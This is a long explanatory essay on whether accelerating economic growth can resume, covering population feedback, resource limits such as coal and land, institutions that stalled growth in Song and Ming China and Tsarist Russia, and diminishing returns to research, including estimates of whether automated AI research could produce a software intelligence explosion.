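If technology starts out growing 2 percent a year and the population shrinks 0.5 percent a year, then with Kremer's values of φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2, technology can never exceed about 6.2 times its starting level. Its growth rate falls to about 1 percent after 50 years and 0.6 percent after 100. Even if ideas did not get harder to find (φ = 1), the limit would be only about 28 times the starting level. A smaller population would have more land per person, but under Kremer's assumptions that adds less than 0.2 percent a year to income per person.

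The weakest assumption is probably that population will keep shrinking for centuries. Our World in Data notes that research by the demographers Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari suggests fertility rises again at very high levels of development. But there is little sign yet of a return to 2.1 births per woman, the rate that would keep population stable. For 24 countries where population has already peaked and women have fewer than 1.4 children each, the United Nations puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1 percent. Even so, the UN expects world population to fall by only about 100 million between the mid-2080s and 2100. Any slowdown in growth from this cause would be gradual and come mostly after this century.

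### Could AI restore the link?

Alexander argues that AI could do what extra children used to do. The argument starts from the claim that world economic growth accelerated along a hyperbola for thousands of years and left it around 1960. The main evidence is a graph of how long the economy took to double, with dates measured as years before 2020. One reader redid the calculation and objected that the result depends heavily on the choice of 2020. If the dates are counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, a straight line also passes close to the recent points, and the break largely disappears. The reader also complained that the graph leaves out several periods, including those when output fell. Alexander responded with a version by Christiano that plots doubling times against the size of the economy. This version needs no end date and shows the same pattern, but it doesn't resolve the complaint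 about missing data.

Alexander also assumes that population drove the acceleration, because each person has some chance of making a discovery. Another reader questioned this, arguing that progress on a problem may depend on the ablest person working on it, so adding people might not speed it up much. But a larger population also has more able people, who can work on more problems at once. A more serious difficulty is that extra people can make everyone poorer, and poor people may have less chance to invent anything. Kremer calculates that extra people would reduce the total number of inventions only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. That seems unlikely, and the evidence from separated regions also supports Alexander's assumption.

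The next claim is that the economy stopped accelerating because population growth did. But the fall in births after the 1960s peak cannot explain a slowdown that began around 1960, because a child born in 1965 would not have started a research career until the late 1980s. Alexander answers part of this by noting that most new technology comes from a few advanced countries, whose populations levelled off earlier. That allows enough time for the effect, but it also makes the coincidence of the two world trends around 1960 weaker evidence for the claim. Alexander accepts that discoveries have also become harder to make, which could have slowed growth even if the population had kept accelerating.

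If AI systems can do research, a richer world can buy more of them, so extra output once again leads to extra researchers. A child takes over twenty years to become a researcher, but a company with enough chips can start another copy of a trained model almost at once. The main objection is that people will remain a bottleneck unless AI can do nearly all of the work.

The link also depends on money going into research. During the demographic transition, parents who grew richer could have raised more children but instead spent more on each one. Similarly, the owners of AI systems decide what to do with the proceeds, and a company may use its chips to serve customers instead of running more research.

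Alexander concludes that accelerating growth could then resume. Whether it would depends on how much harder discoveries become, and Kremer's equations suggest that a smaller increase in difficulty would stop the acceleration in a loop through AI researchers than in the population loop. Suppose that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast (ψ = 1). In the population loop, 1 percent better technology led to 3 percent more people, so growth could accelerate as long as φ was above −2. Now suppose that the world spends a fixed share of its output on AI researchers, that each costs the same as before, and that people still do all the other work. Then 1 percent better technology means 1 percent more output and only 1 percent more researchers, so growth accelerates only if φ is above 0.

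Cheaper AI researchers would lower that threshold, because the same money would buy more of them. AI that can do other kinds of work would also lower it. If AI could do every job, extra output would pay for extra workers throughout the economy, much as extra food once supported extra people, and the threshold would fall back to −2.

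## Land, energy and other resource limits

Falling births are one explanation for why population growth slowed after the 1960s. An older one, which goes back to Malthus, is that a growing population runs short of land, food or fuel. Scarcity held growth back for most of history, but seldom stopped it permanently.

### Fixed ceilings and rising ones

Carrying capacity is the largest population that an environment can support indefinitely. In the logistic equation it is written as K, and the population's growth rate falls steadily as the population approaches it. A population that would grow by 3 percent a year when far below K grows by only 0.3 percent a year at nine tenths of K. Kremer contrasts this pattern with human population, whose growth rate rose as it got larger for most of history.

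A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling can't describe the human past, but one with a rising ceiling might. Suppose that better farming raises the ceiling, K, by 0.5 percent a year. The population then settles at about 83 percent of K, where it also grows by 0.5 percent a year. People in this example are always short of land, but the population keeps growing. If a larger population also raises K faster, as in Kremer's model, growth accelerates. So a shortage of resources doesn't show that a population is about to stop growing.

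The economist Ester Boserup argued that shortage makes people adopt better techniques. Kremer doubts that this was the main cause of progress. If it were, people should have put less effort into invention as they got richer, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

### Economies that ran on plants

In Kremer's equations, technology can multiply the yield of land forever. The historian Tony Wrigley, in *The Path to Sustained Growth*, argues that there was a physical limit until people turned to coal. He uses the term "organic economy" for one that gets nearly all its energy, and most of its raw materials, from plants. Plants fed the people and animals who did the work, and wood supplied the heat. Even metal goods depended on plants, because smelting ore took large amounts of wood or charcoal.

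Plants capture only a small part of the energy in sunlight. Wrigley cites estimates of 0.2 percent for wheat and 0.5 percent for maize, while Warde (2024), in *The organic economy*, puts the overall figure at 0.1 percent. People and animals use much of the energy in their food to stay alive. In Wrigley's example, a man needs 1,500 kilocalories a day before he does any work. If his food falls from 3,500 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, the energy he has left for work halves.

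Uses of land also competed with one another, so more sheep meant less grain or less woodland. As output grew, farmers had to cultivate poorer land or work existing fields harder, so each extra worker added less. Wrigley calculates that producing a ton of bar iron took about 30 tons of dry wood, and that an acre of woodland yielded about one ton a year. A forest covering 30,000 square miles of Britain could therefore have supplied enough wood for only about 650,000 tons of iron a year.

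The limit on energy from plants hardly mattered to hunter-gatherers, who used a tiny fraction of what plants captured. It mattered more as farming improved and people used more of that energy.

Coal is also the product of photosynthesis, but it built up over millions of years. Miners could extract this stock as fast as they could dig, without waiting for the next year's growth. In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley gives figures for energy use in England and Wales, here in petajoules (one is the energy in about 34,000 tons of coal):

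| Decade | Coal | Firewood | People and draught animals | Total, with wind and water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1561–70 | 7 | 21 | 36 | 65 |
| 1650–59 | 39 | 22 | 54 | 117 |
| 1700–09 | 84 | 22 | 60 | 169 |
| 1750–59 | 141 | 23 | 63 | 231 |
| 1800–09 | 409 | 19 | 76 | 517 |
| 1850–59 | 1,689 | 2 | 118 | 1,835 |

Coal use in England and Wales in the 1850s was equivalent to about 58 million tons a year. Wrigley generously estimates that plants covering every acre of the two countries could have captured energy equivalent to 56 million tons. Getting as much heat from firewood as from the coal would have taken around 115 million acres of woodland, three times the area of the two countries.

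Coal removed this limit in stages. It could replace wood for heating houses and salt pans, but its impurities spoiled iron, and ironmakers needed decades of trial and error to solve that problem. Motion still came mostly from muscle until engineers developed an effective steam engine. The first steam engines mainly pumped water out of coal mines, so burning coal helped miners reach more of it.

According to Warde, Britain turned to coal because it was cheaper than wood, not because the country had run out of trees. A miner could supply more energy than a woodcutter, and coal cost less to transport. The table is consistent with this, because firewood use stayed level for two centuries while coal use grew.

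Economists disagree about how much coal contributed to Britain's growth. Gregory Clark points out in *Coal Is the Wrong Materialism* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that the coalfields of north-east England were as close to Amsterdam as to London, so the Dutch could have used the same coal. *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2007) uses coal and firewood prices to estimate what would have happened without coal. Its results, which Economics Observatory describes as admittedly speculative, suggest that Britain's coal deposits contributed almost nothing to growth in that period.

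Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, used the sizes of European cities to reach a very different conclusion. Cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750 but much faster afterwards, and they estimated that coal accounted for around 60 percent of urban growth from 1750 to 1900. Some of those cities probably drew people from others, so coal's effect on total growth may have been smaller.

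Clark's point about the Dutch is a good argument that coal alone didn't start the Industrial Revolution, but a much weaker one that growth could have continued without coal. Clark accepts that coal shaped the later Industrial Revolution, and it is hard to see how plants could have supplied as much energy as it used.

### Did scarcity end the acceleration of the 1960s?

If resources had run short in the 1960s, we would expect deaths to have risen and incomes to have fallen. If people were instead choosing smaller families as they grew richer, we would expect births and deaths to have both fallen while incomes rose.

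Birth rates alone can't settle the question, because scarcity can also lower them. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* explains that Malthus distinguished "positive checks", such as famine and disease, from "preventive checks", meaning restrictions on marriage. In early modern England, marriage customs made the birth rate respond to economic conditions, which according to Wrigley kept the population a safe distance from disaster. A shortage that worked this way would lower births without raising deaths, but it would still make people poorer, so income is a better measure.

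World income per person rose every year from 1960 to 1969, by a third in total, according to World Bank data in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*. Van Dijk, Saghai and colleagues (2020) report in *Global Food Demand Projections* that it has almost tripled since the 1960s. The life expectancy and birth figures below come from Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*, and the cereal figures come from Our World in Data's *Global cereal production has grown much faster than population*.

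| Measure | If resources ran short | If people chose smaller families | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy | Falls, unless births fall enough | Rises | 54.0 years in 1965, 73.8 in 2026 |
| Births per woman | May fall | Falls | 5.07 in 1965, 2.23 in 2026 |
| Income per person | Falls | Rises | Almost tripled |
| Cereals per person | Falls | Need not fall | Up by about a third, 1961–2023 |

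Fourie notes in *Why Should We Thank Neil Armstrong for Our Daily Bread?* that the death rate fell from 13.5 per thousand people in 1968 to 8.8 in 2021, even though 2021 was a pandemic year. On its own, this would have made the population grow faster. Population growth was about 21 per thousand in 1968, so the birth rate must have been about 34 per thousand, compared with 16 in 2025. The fall in the birth rate therefore accounts for more than the whole slowdown in population growth.

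One large famine occurred around this time, in China, where millions of people were starving in 1960 after the government forced farmers into communes. World life expectancy that year was only 47.8 years. But the famine came before population growth peaked, and the recovery from it helped produce the peak. According to Our World in Data, researchers now blame famines less on an overall shortage of food and more on public policy.

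The evidence against scarcity as the cause is therefore strong. It is less clear whether food would have kept up if births had not fallen. Cereal output grew 3.5-fold between 1961 and 2023, or about 2.0 percent a year, mostly because yields rose. Population grew by 1.6 percent a year on average, but if it had kept growing at its peak rate of 2.1 percent, it would have slightly outpaced cereals. If population had followed von Foerster's curve, 26.6 billion people would have shared the 2020 harvest, each with less than a third as much grain as people actually had. Farmers would surely have grown more to meet the demand, though probably not three times as much. Falling births may therefore have ended the acceleration before a food shortage could have.

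### The case that the limits are still ahead

Rising incomes don't rule out a shortage later, because people can live well for a time by using up a stock of resources. Rees argues in *The Human Ecology of Overshoot* (2023) that fossil fuels and modern science suspended the checks that once held population back, and that a large fall in population is now inevitable. Wrigley also thinks long-term dependence on a stock of fuel is dangerous.

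In *The Next 2 Billion*, the economist David Lam (2025) finds that food production has grown faster than population in every region over the past 60 years, and that there have been no significant shortages of non-renewable resources. He is more concerned about water and carbon dioxide, because water levels in many aquifers are falling and warming threatens progress generally. In *How will two billion more people affect food, water, energy, and CO2?*, Lam attributes the difference to prices. When food or metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people produce more of it or use less. But pumping groundwater or emitting carbon dioxide often costs the user little, so people have little incentive to cut back.

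Food production also shows some warning signs. Lam (2023), in *Has the world survived the population bomb?*, reports that progress has slowed and that food output per person has recently fallen in Africa. The demographer Stan Becker, in *Rapid population growth continues and food production may decline with global warming*, criticises Lam's earlier work for virtually ignoring other species and ecosystems, and for devoting less than two of its 28 pages to the dangers ahead.

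Slower population growth won't solve the climate problem by itself. Lam simulated the world in 2084 with and without the population changes that the UN expects. Food consumption rose 45 percent from its 2019 level with those changes and 15 percent without them, but carbon emissions fell by about half either way. Most of the extra people will live in poor countries, where emissions per person are very low, while populations in richer countries shrink. The halving depends on assumptions about how quickly energy use becomes cleaner.

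The best-known forecast of collapse is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the "standard run", industry must spend more and more of its capital extracting the remaining non-renewable resources. Industrial output falls, food and medical care decline with it, and a rising death rate ends population growth during the twenty-first century. Doubling the initial resources lets industry grow for longer, until pollution causes the collapse instead.

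The extra resources add little time because use grows exponentially. A stock that would last 250 years at today's rate of use lasts about 60 years if use grows by 4 percent a year, and a stock twice as large lasts about 76. But this calculation assumes that people keep needing the same resource. World3 had no explicit prices to make people use less of a scarce resource or switch to another, which was one of economists' main objections to it.

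In 2008, Graham Turner of Australia's national science agency compared the scenarios with three decades of data and found that the standard run fitted better than two more hopeful scenarios. When Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021, the closest matches were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. These scenarios hardly diverge before about 2020, so a good match up to then shows that the model captured the growth phase but is little evidence about whether a collapse will follow. In the standard run, scarcity does not explain the slowdown of the 1960s, because deaths rise only decades later.

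Roodman's simulated economy collapses in a similar way. Its growth accelerates until production runs down the natural resources it needs. Solar energy slowly renews these resources, and at first they help the economy so much that it takes off a thousand years earlier than it otherwise would.

The simulation shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of past growth without predicting infinite output. It can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is, because Roodman fixed the damage that each unit of output does, so people in the model never switch to cleaner energy or protect their water, however scarce resources become. Roodman therefore treats the result as a sign that accelerating growth is unstable, and hopes that the scenario is unrealistic.

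### When a fixed input stops growth

A fixed input stops growth only if people can neither replace it nor get more out of it. English ironmakers replaced charcoal with fuel made from coal. Farmers have mostly been unable to replace land, but they raised yields enough to feed far more people from nearly the same area. Those higher yields depended partly on replacing older energy sources with fossil fuels, which supply most of the huge amount of energy needed to make artificial fertiliser.

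When an input is limited, output can still grow as people learn to get more out of that input, but learning takes time and can limit how fast output grows. If nothing can replace land and better methods raise its maximum yield by 2 percent a year, food output can't grow faster than that for long, however quickly the other inputs grow. Accelerating growth that depends on food then slows to steady exponential growth. Chips could limit AI research in the same way if software gets more out of each chip but can't replace chips.

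Some limits also apply only to a particular technology. Warde calculates that to supply Europe's present energy use from plants, the continent's land would have to be about 30 times more productive than it was before coal. Solar panels use the same sunlight but turn about a fifth of it into electricity, at least 20 times the share that crops capture. The limit Wrigley describes was real, but it came from how little sunlight plants capture, not from a shortage of sunlight.

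## Institutions that stalled growth or reversed it

An institutional brake is a rule, ruler or organised interest that prevents people from using knowledge or resources they already have, such as a craft guild that bans a faster machine. These brakes sometimes hold output far below what land, fuel and knowledge allow. War and plague instead destroy people and equipment, and in ordinary scarcity the resource is missing. A rough test for an institutional brake is whether output would rise if the rule disappeared and nothing else changed. The causes often overlap, for example when an invading army installs a new ruler with new rules.

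### Growth that faded

In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), the sociologist Jack Goldstone rejects the idea that economies hardly grew before the Industrial Revolution. He describes "efflorescences", sustained periods in which population and living standards both rose, towns grew and technology improved. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912). In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (2015), Goldstone says growth is modern only if income per person keeps accelerating because people adopt innovations in many areas, including energy, transport and the organisation of government. Britain achieved this between 1700 and 1900.

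A burst of growth could fade quickly, as it did in Holland. According to *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025), income per person there doubled between the 1540s and the 1620s, growing by 0.87 percent a year. It then fell by 0.86 percent a year until the 1660s, a total loss of more than a quarter.

Qing China fits the definition less well. Newer estimates show its population tripling between 1700 and 1840 while income per person fell by about 40 percent.

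### Song China

The Song dynasty ruled all or part of China from 960 to 1279. Its ironmakers were smelting with coke in the eleventh century, and Chinese ships were larger and more seaworthy than Europe's well before 1400. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, estimated Chinese output decade by decade. The table converts their index numbers into numbers of people and 1990 dollars, which adjust for differences in prices.

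| Year | Population (millions) | Total output (1120 = 100) | Income per person (1990 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 980 | 37 | 34 | 830 |
| 1020 | 49 | 55 | 1,020 |
| 1120 | 125 | 100 | 730 |
| 1400 | 72 | 60 | 770 |
| 1500 | 117 | 101 | 790 |
| 1700 | 138 | 156 | 1,030 |
| 1840 | 412 | 270 | 600 |

Between 980 and 1120, Song China's population grew by about 0.87 percent a year, roughly twelve times Kremer's world average for the years 1 to 1600. But income per person peaked around 1020 and fell by 28 percent over the next century, before the Song lost northern China. Broadberry and Zhai find that population was outgrowing land and other inputs.

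Between 1120 and 1400, China lost about 40 percent of its output and a slightly larger share of its population. Output did not return to its 1120 level until about 1500. The average person was no poorer, but losing so many people was a severe setback for a feedback loop that depends on the number of inventors.

These figures are uncertain. Deng (2013) points out in *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China, 960–1127* that the Song government left women out of its tax registers, so nobody knows the true population. But sales of salt, which people eat in fairly constant amounts, also grew by about 1 percent a year, so the rapid population growth was probably real. Estimates of iron output range from 10,000 to 114,000 tonnes a year. Broadberry and colleagues cut their income figures for the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) by about 14 percent on average after the economist Peter Solar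 found a problem with their estimates of government spending. They have no estimates between 1120 and 1400, when the reversal happened.

Liu (2015) blames the first Ming emperor, Zhu Yuanzhang, who reigned from 1368 to 1398. Zhu wanted a country of self-sufficient villages that hardly used money. His government redistributed property, conscripted artisans and forced many people to move. The money supply shrank, and the government's new notes soon became almost worthless. Liu finds that soldiers' pay, measured in grain, fell steeply between about 1050 and 1400.

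The historian Kenneth Pomeranz, reviewing Liu's book *The Chinese Market Economy, 1000-1500*, accepts that these policies did serious and lasting damage but doubts that they explain nearly all of the decline (Pomeranz, 2017). Soldiers' pay is a poor guide to how most people lived, because governments didn't hire soldiers in a normal labour market and most households farmed. Three sets of northern invaders, including the Mongols, had also conquered the north. Wars then brought the Ming to power, and two Ming heirs later fought a civil war. Enormous floods on the Yellow River made it impossible to rebuild the Song canals.

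Liu's own regional estimates seem to support Pomeranz. Income per person in north China may have fallen by as much as half between 1121 and 1420, while output per person in the Yangzi Delta, further south, stayed about the same. Zhu ruled both regions, but the invasions and floods mostly struck the north. Most scholars place China's turning point between the early thirteenth and late fourteenth centuries, according to *Was There a “Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point”?*. That period includes both the Mongol conquest and Zhu's reign, so the dates don't settle the question.

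War and flood therefore probably did much of the damage, and Ming policy deepened it or delayed the recovery by an unknown amount. The harshest policies did not last. Pomeranz notes that forced migration had ended by about 1425 and that the conscription of artisans broke down during the fifteenth century. The government that remained was too weak to supply the money traders needed. Some economic historians also think that the later Qing state was too small to protect markets from bandits, local strongmen and its own corrupt clerks. So a government can also hold growth back by doing too little.

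### Fewer and milder reversals

If growth often faded, lasting growth may have depended on preventing reversals. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, examined this by separating the years in which income per person rose from the years in which it fell. Long-run growth, g, is then

g = (share of years growing × average rise) + (share of years shrinking × average fall)

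where a fall counts as a negative number. The table gives the two terms in percentage points a year.

| Countries and period | From growing years | From shrinking years | Long-run growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1700–1750 | 1.48 | −1.33 | 0.15 |
| Britain, 1750–1800 | 1.34 | −0.91 | 0.43 |
| 18 Western countries, 1820–1870 | 2.47 | −1.08 | 1.40 |
| The same 18, 1950–2008 | 2.72 | −0.16 | 2.55 |
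| Poorest countries, 1950–2011 | 2.48 | −1.63 | 0.85 |
| Richest countries, 1950–2011 | 3.19 | −0.37 | 2.83 |

In the 18 Western countries, less shrinking accounts for 79 percent of the improvement between the two periods. Poor countries grew at least as fast as rich ones in the years when they grew, but the poorest shrank in almost 37 percent of years, compared with 16 percent for the richest. In Britain, growth in the years when the economy grew slowed from 2.85 to 2.47 percent during the early Industrial Revolution, and the whole improvement came from less shrinking.

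Broadberry and Wallis find that the obvious causes explain too little. Harvests were volatile, for example, but if farming had been as small a share of medieval Britain's economy as it was in the nineteenth century, annual growth would have risen only from 0.16 to 0.18 percent. They conclude that the ultimate cause was institutions that kept politics stable. Between 1875 and 2015, about 4 percent of governments in the 18 countries ended through a coup, an invasion or some other breach of the rules, compared with 25 percent elsewhere. But poverty can also cause coups, and among middle-income countries, the richer ones had fewer political upheavals yet no fewer years of shrinking.

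Their case against technology as the cause is also weaker than their accounting. They argue that faster technological progress would have raised growth in good years, but growth in those years fell. That doesn't follow if economies were also becoming less volatile. Suppose income rises 3 percent one year and falls 3 percent the next, so that growth averages zero. Better technology then adds 1 point to growth every year, while steadier harvests make each rise and fall 1 point smaller. Income still rises 3 percent in good years but falls only 1 percent in bad years, so growth averages 1 percent. Technology accounts for the whole increase in the average, even though growth improved only in bad years.

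Broadberry and Zhai give some support to this reading. They attribute 0.31 of the 0.34 percent annual growth in British income per person between the 1690s and 1830s to productivity, meaning growth that extra labour, schooling, capital and land don't explain. Productivity includes better organisation as well as better machines, so institutions could have contributed to this growth.

Whatever their cause, reversals set back a feedback loop because each round builds on the gains of the last. Italy and Spain had repeated spurts of growth before 1800, but they lost the gains and made little or no lasting progress.

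### When incumbents block new technology

New technology makes some people's skills, equipment or power worth less. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that people who would lose in the market often turn to politics to stop the technology. They have an advantage there because the losses fall heavily on a few people who can organise, while the gains are spread thinly over many who don't.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply a similar argument to rulers. A ruler could let a new industry grow and then tax it, but this doesn't help him if he expects its owners or workers to overthrow him first. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that rulers are most likely to block change when they have few competitors but still fear losing power. Rulers who face strong competition could lose power if they block change and fall behind, and secure rulers have less to fear from allowing it.

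Russia under Tsar Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, is a main example of institutions slowing growth. His finance minister, Egor Kankrin, opposed railways partly because he thought easier travel would unsettle society. Until 1842 the country had only one railway, a short line from St Petersburg to the tsar's palaces. In 1849 the government barred new spinning mills and iron foundries in Moscow because it feared a concentration of workers. Russians could have bought the technology from abroad, so the obstacle was institutional. Government resistance weakened after Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–1856, when the government recognised that poor transport was a military danger and began building railways on a large scale.

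Medieval English clothmaking is a counterexample. Workers traditionally thickened woven cloth by pounding it in water, a process called fulling, but watermills could do the pounding instead. After the Black Death made labour expensive, clothmakers had more reason to use the mills. They moved from the old towns of eastern England to the countryside in the west, where the rivers ran faster and the urban guilds had no authority to enforce their restrictions. England changed from an exporter of raw wool into an exporter of cloth. Broadberry and Zhai also credit heavy taxes on wool exports for this change, so escaping the guilds was only part of the reason.

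### Why the world kept growing

Local obstacles seldom stopped growth everywhere, because people elsewhere carried on. Spanish and Portuguese sailors pioneered the ocean trade routes, Dutch merchants took over much of the trade, and the British then overtook the Dutch. Productivity in Holland fell by 0.95 percent a year between the 1620s and 1660s, but in Britain it rose by 0.49 percent a year between the 1640s and 1690s. The Dutch merchant fleet shrank from 568,000 to 450,000 tonnes of carrying capacity between 1670 and 1780, while Britain's grew from 260,000 to a million. Rivalry also contributed to the Dutch decline, because British and French trade restrictions hurt Dutch merchants.

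In Kremer's simple model, if a government ruling a fifth of the world's people stops all invention at home, the world has a fifth fewer inventors and its technology improves a fifth more slowly than it otherwise would. The rate of improvement still rises as the population elsewhere grows, so the acceleration is delayed but doesn't end.

The delay can be long when ideas don't spread. Broadberry and Wallis point out that the English ironmaker Abraham Darby had to rediscover coke smelting about seven hundred years after its use in Song China. The Tasmanians, cut off by the sea, had no neighbours to copy from.

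### When a brake works for a whole system

Institutions can slow growth across a whole system if one authority controls everyone who might otherwise continue it. China came closer to this than Europe did. In 1700 one government ruled 138 million Chinese, while Great Britain had 6.2 million people and the Netherlands 1.9 million. The economist Justin Lin, as summarised by Broadberry and Zhai, thinks China's bureaucracy and its political and ideological unity blocked the growth of modern science. Song China fits this argument poorly because it also had an imperial bureaucracy but was highly inventive. However, the Song had dangerous enemies on their borders, and Pomeranz notes that their military spending stimulated the iron industry.

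Even without central control, one party can slow an industry if all the rivals depend on something it can withhold. English kings had this kind of power over wool. For much of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, export duties exceeded 40 percent of the price, which put foreign clothmakers who needed English wool at a disadvantage. But English clothmakers kept using it, so the tax moved production to England instead of ending it. To slow the whole industry, England would have had to limit its own use as well.

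Rivals can also agree to hold back, but each must prefer everyone stopping to everyone continuing, and must be able to detect and punish cheating. The agreement must also include everyone able to continue. Even if all the English guild towns had agreed to ban fulling mills, the villages could have kept building them. Similarly, a law in one country, or a voluntary pause or poor coordination at one AI company, would only partly slow the field if capable rivals remained free to continue.

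## Diminishing returns to research

When a guild or a tsar blocked a machine in one place, people elsewhere could keep building it, but a shortage of good ideas affects everyone in a field at once because they all have the same discoveries left to make. If good ideas in AI run low, progress could slow even as AI systems do more and more of the research.

### Jones's equation

Charles Jones devised the research equation that Kremer borrowed in order to explain why economic growth had stayed steady while the number of researchers multiplied. Applied to AI, it is

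dA/dt = g × R^ψ × A^φ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and R is research effort, which combines people, AI systems and experiments. The constant g sets the pace.

As in Kremer's version, φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is below 1 if each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. If φ is 0.5 and research effort stays constant, the percentage growth rate of efficiency halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled.

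The other exponent, ψ, is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. At ψ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by only 74 percent.

When φ is below 1, efficiency can keep growing at a constant percentage rate only if research effort grows too. The ratio between their growth rates is the returns to research effort:

r = growth in efficiency / growth in effort = ψ / (1 − φ)

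With φ = 0.5 and ψ = 0.8, r is 1.6, so each doubling of effort eventually yields 1.6 doublings of efficiency.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 7 percent a year. A given amount of effort therefore added only an eighteenth as much to the growth rate by the end of that period. The economists found the same pattern in farming and medicine.

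Chips improved by 35 percent a year while research effort grew by 7 percent, so r was about 5, which is high even though research productivity fell 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues' result shows that φ was well below 1, but it doesn't rule out acceleration in a loop where research effort grows in step with what the research produces.

Chip design was partly a self-reinforcing loop, because engineers used computers to design the next computers. The loop was evidently too weak to sustain growth without adding more and more people. If it had been strong enough, progress would have sped up as human effort grew, but it stayed roughly exponential for decades. Most of the growth in research effort came from companies hiring more engineers.

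Moore's law is a good parallel for AI research because chip progress continued even as new ideas became much harder to find. The parallel no longer holds if AI can itself supply the extra researchers needed to sustain progress, because chip companies had to recruit and pay each new engineer.

### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI does all of the research, the amount of hardware is fixed, and 1 percent more efficiency lets a laboratory run 1 percent more AI researchers. If research effort then grows in proportion to A, Jones's equation becomes

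dA/dt = k × A^(ψ+φ)

The growth exponent is p = ψ + φ. It is above 1 whenever r is above 1, so growth accelerates. The exact relation is

p = 1 + ψ(1 − 1/r)

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an illustration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same chips can run two systems. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months if the pattern continued. Progress is exponential if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

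The table shows what different values of r would mean if researchers never duplicated each other's work (ψ = 1) and the first doubling took 30 days.

| r | Growth exponent p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 135% | 98 days |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 89% | 19 days |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 72% | 8 days |
| 3 | 1.67 | 63% | 5 days |

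Progress below the threshold can still be very fast at first. At r = 0.7, efficiency would rise 32-fold in about ten months before the slowdown became severe. Duplication makes the acceleration milder for any given r. For example, if ψ is 0.5 and r is 1.9, p is only 1.24.

### Estimates of r for AI

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so they don't have to measure φ and ψ separately. For algorithms in general, Forethought uses a median improvement of 28 percent a year and growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of about 4. Most of the other estimates it collects come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

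| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computer hardware | about 7 |

The estimate for image recognition has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even that field could be on either side of the threshold.

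Eth and Davidson raise the estimates for two reasons. Better ways of using a finished model multiply the gains from training it more efficiently, and new models can do things that older ones couldn't do at all. Each might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while researchers had more and more hardware for experiments. Researchers may have been finding the easy ideas at each new scale of computing, and with hardware fixed there would be no new scales.

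In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on newer estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years.

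The time a tenfold speed-up takes depends heavily on r. If efficiency starts out tripling every year and there is no duplication, the equation gives 1.7 years at r = 1.9 but nearly five years at r = 1.2. Full automation would probably bring a faster start, which would shorten both times. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

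### Why these estimates are fragile

Ho and Whitfill doubt their own estimates. Their range comes from measuring research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a design feature that came from work on image recognition. Counting only work inside AI companies has a similar problem, because the companies also use academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would raise r.

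A second estimate uses OpenAI's spending and staff between 2022 and 2025. The company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Compute made up about two thirds of research spending, so the combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency grew threefold a year. That gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold.

These figures describe a company whose supply of chips was growing quickly. If the supply of chips for experiments stopped growing and only the number of AI researchers increased, Ho and Whitfill estimate that r would fall by a factor of three, because labour contributed only a third of the effort. Even their highest estimate, 1.9, would become about 0.6. The right size of the cut depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

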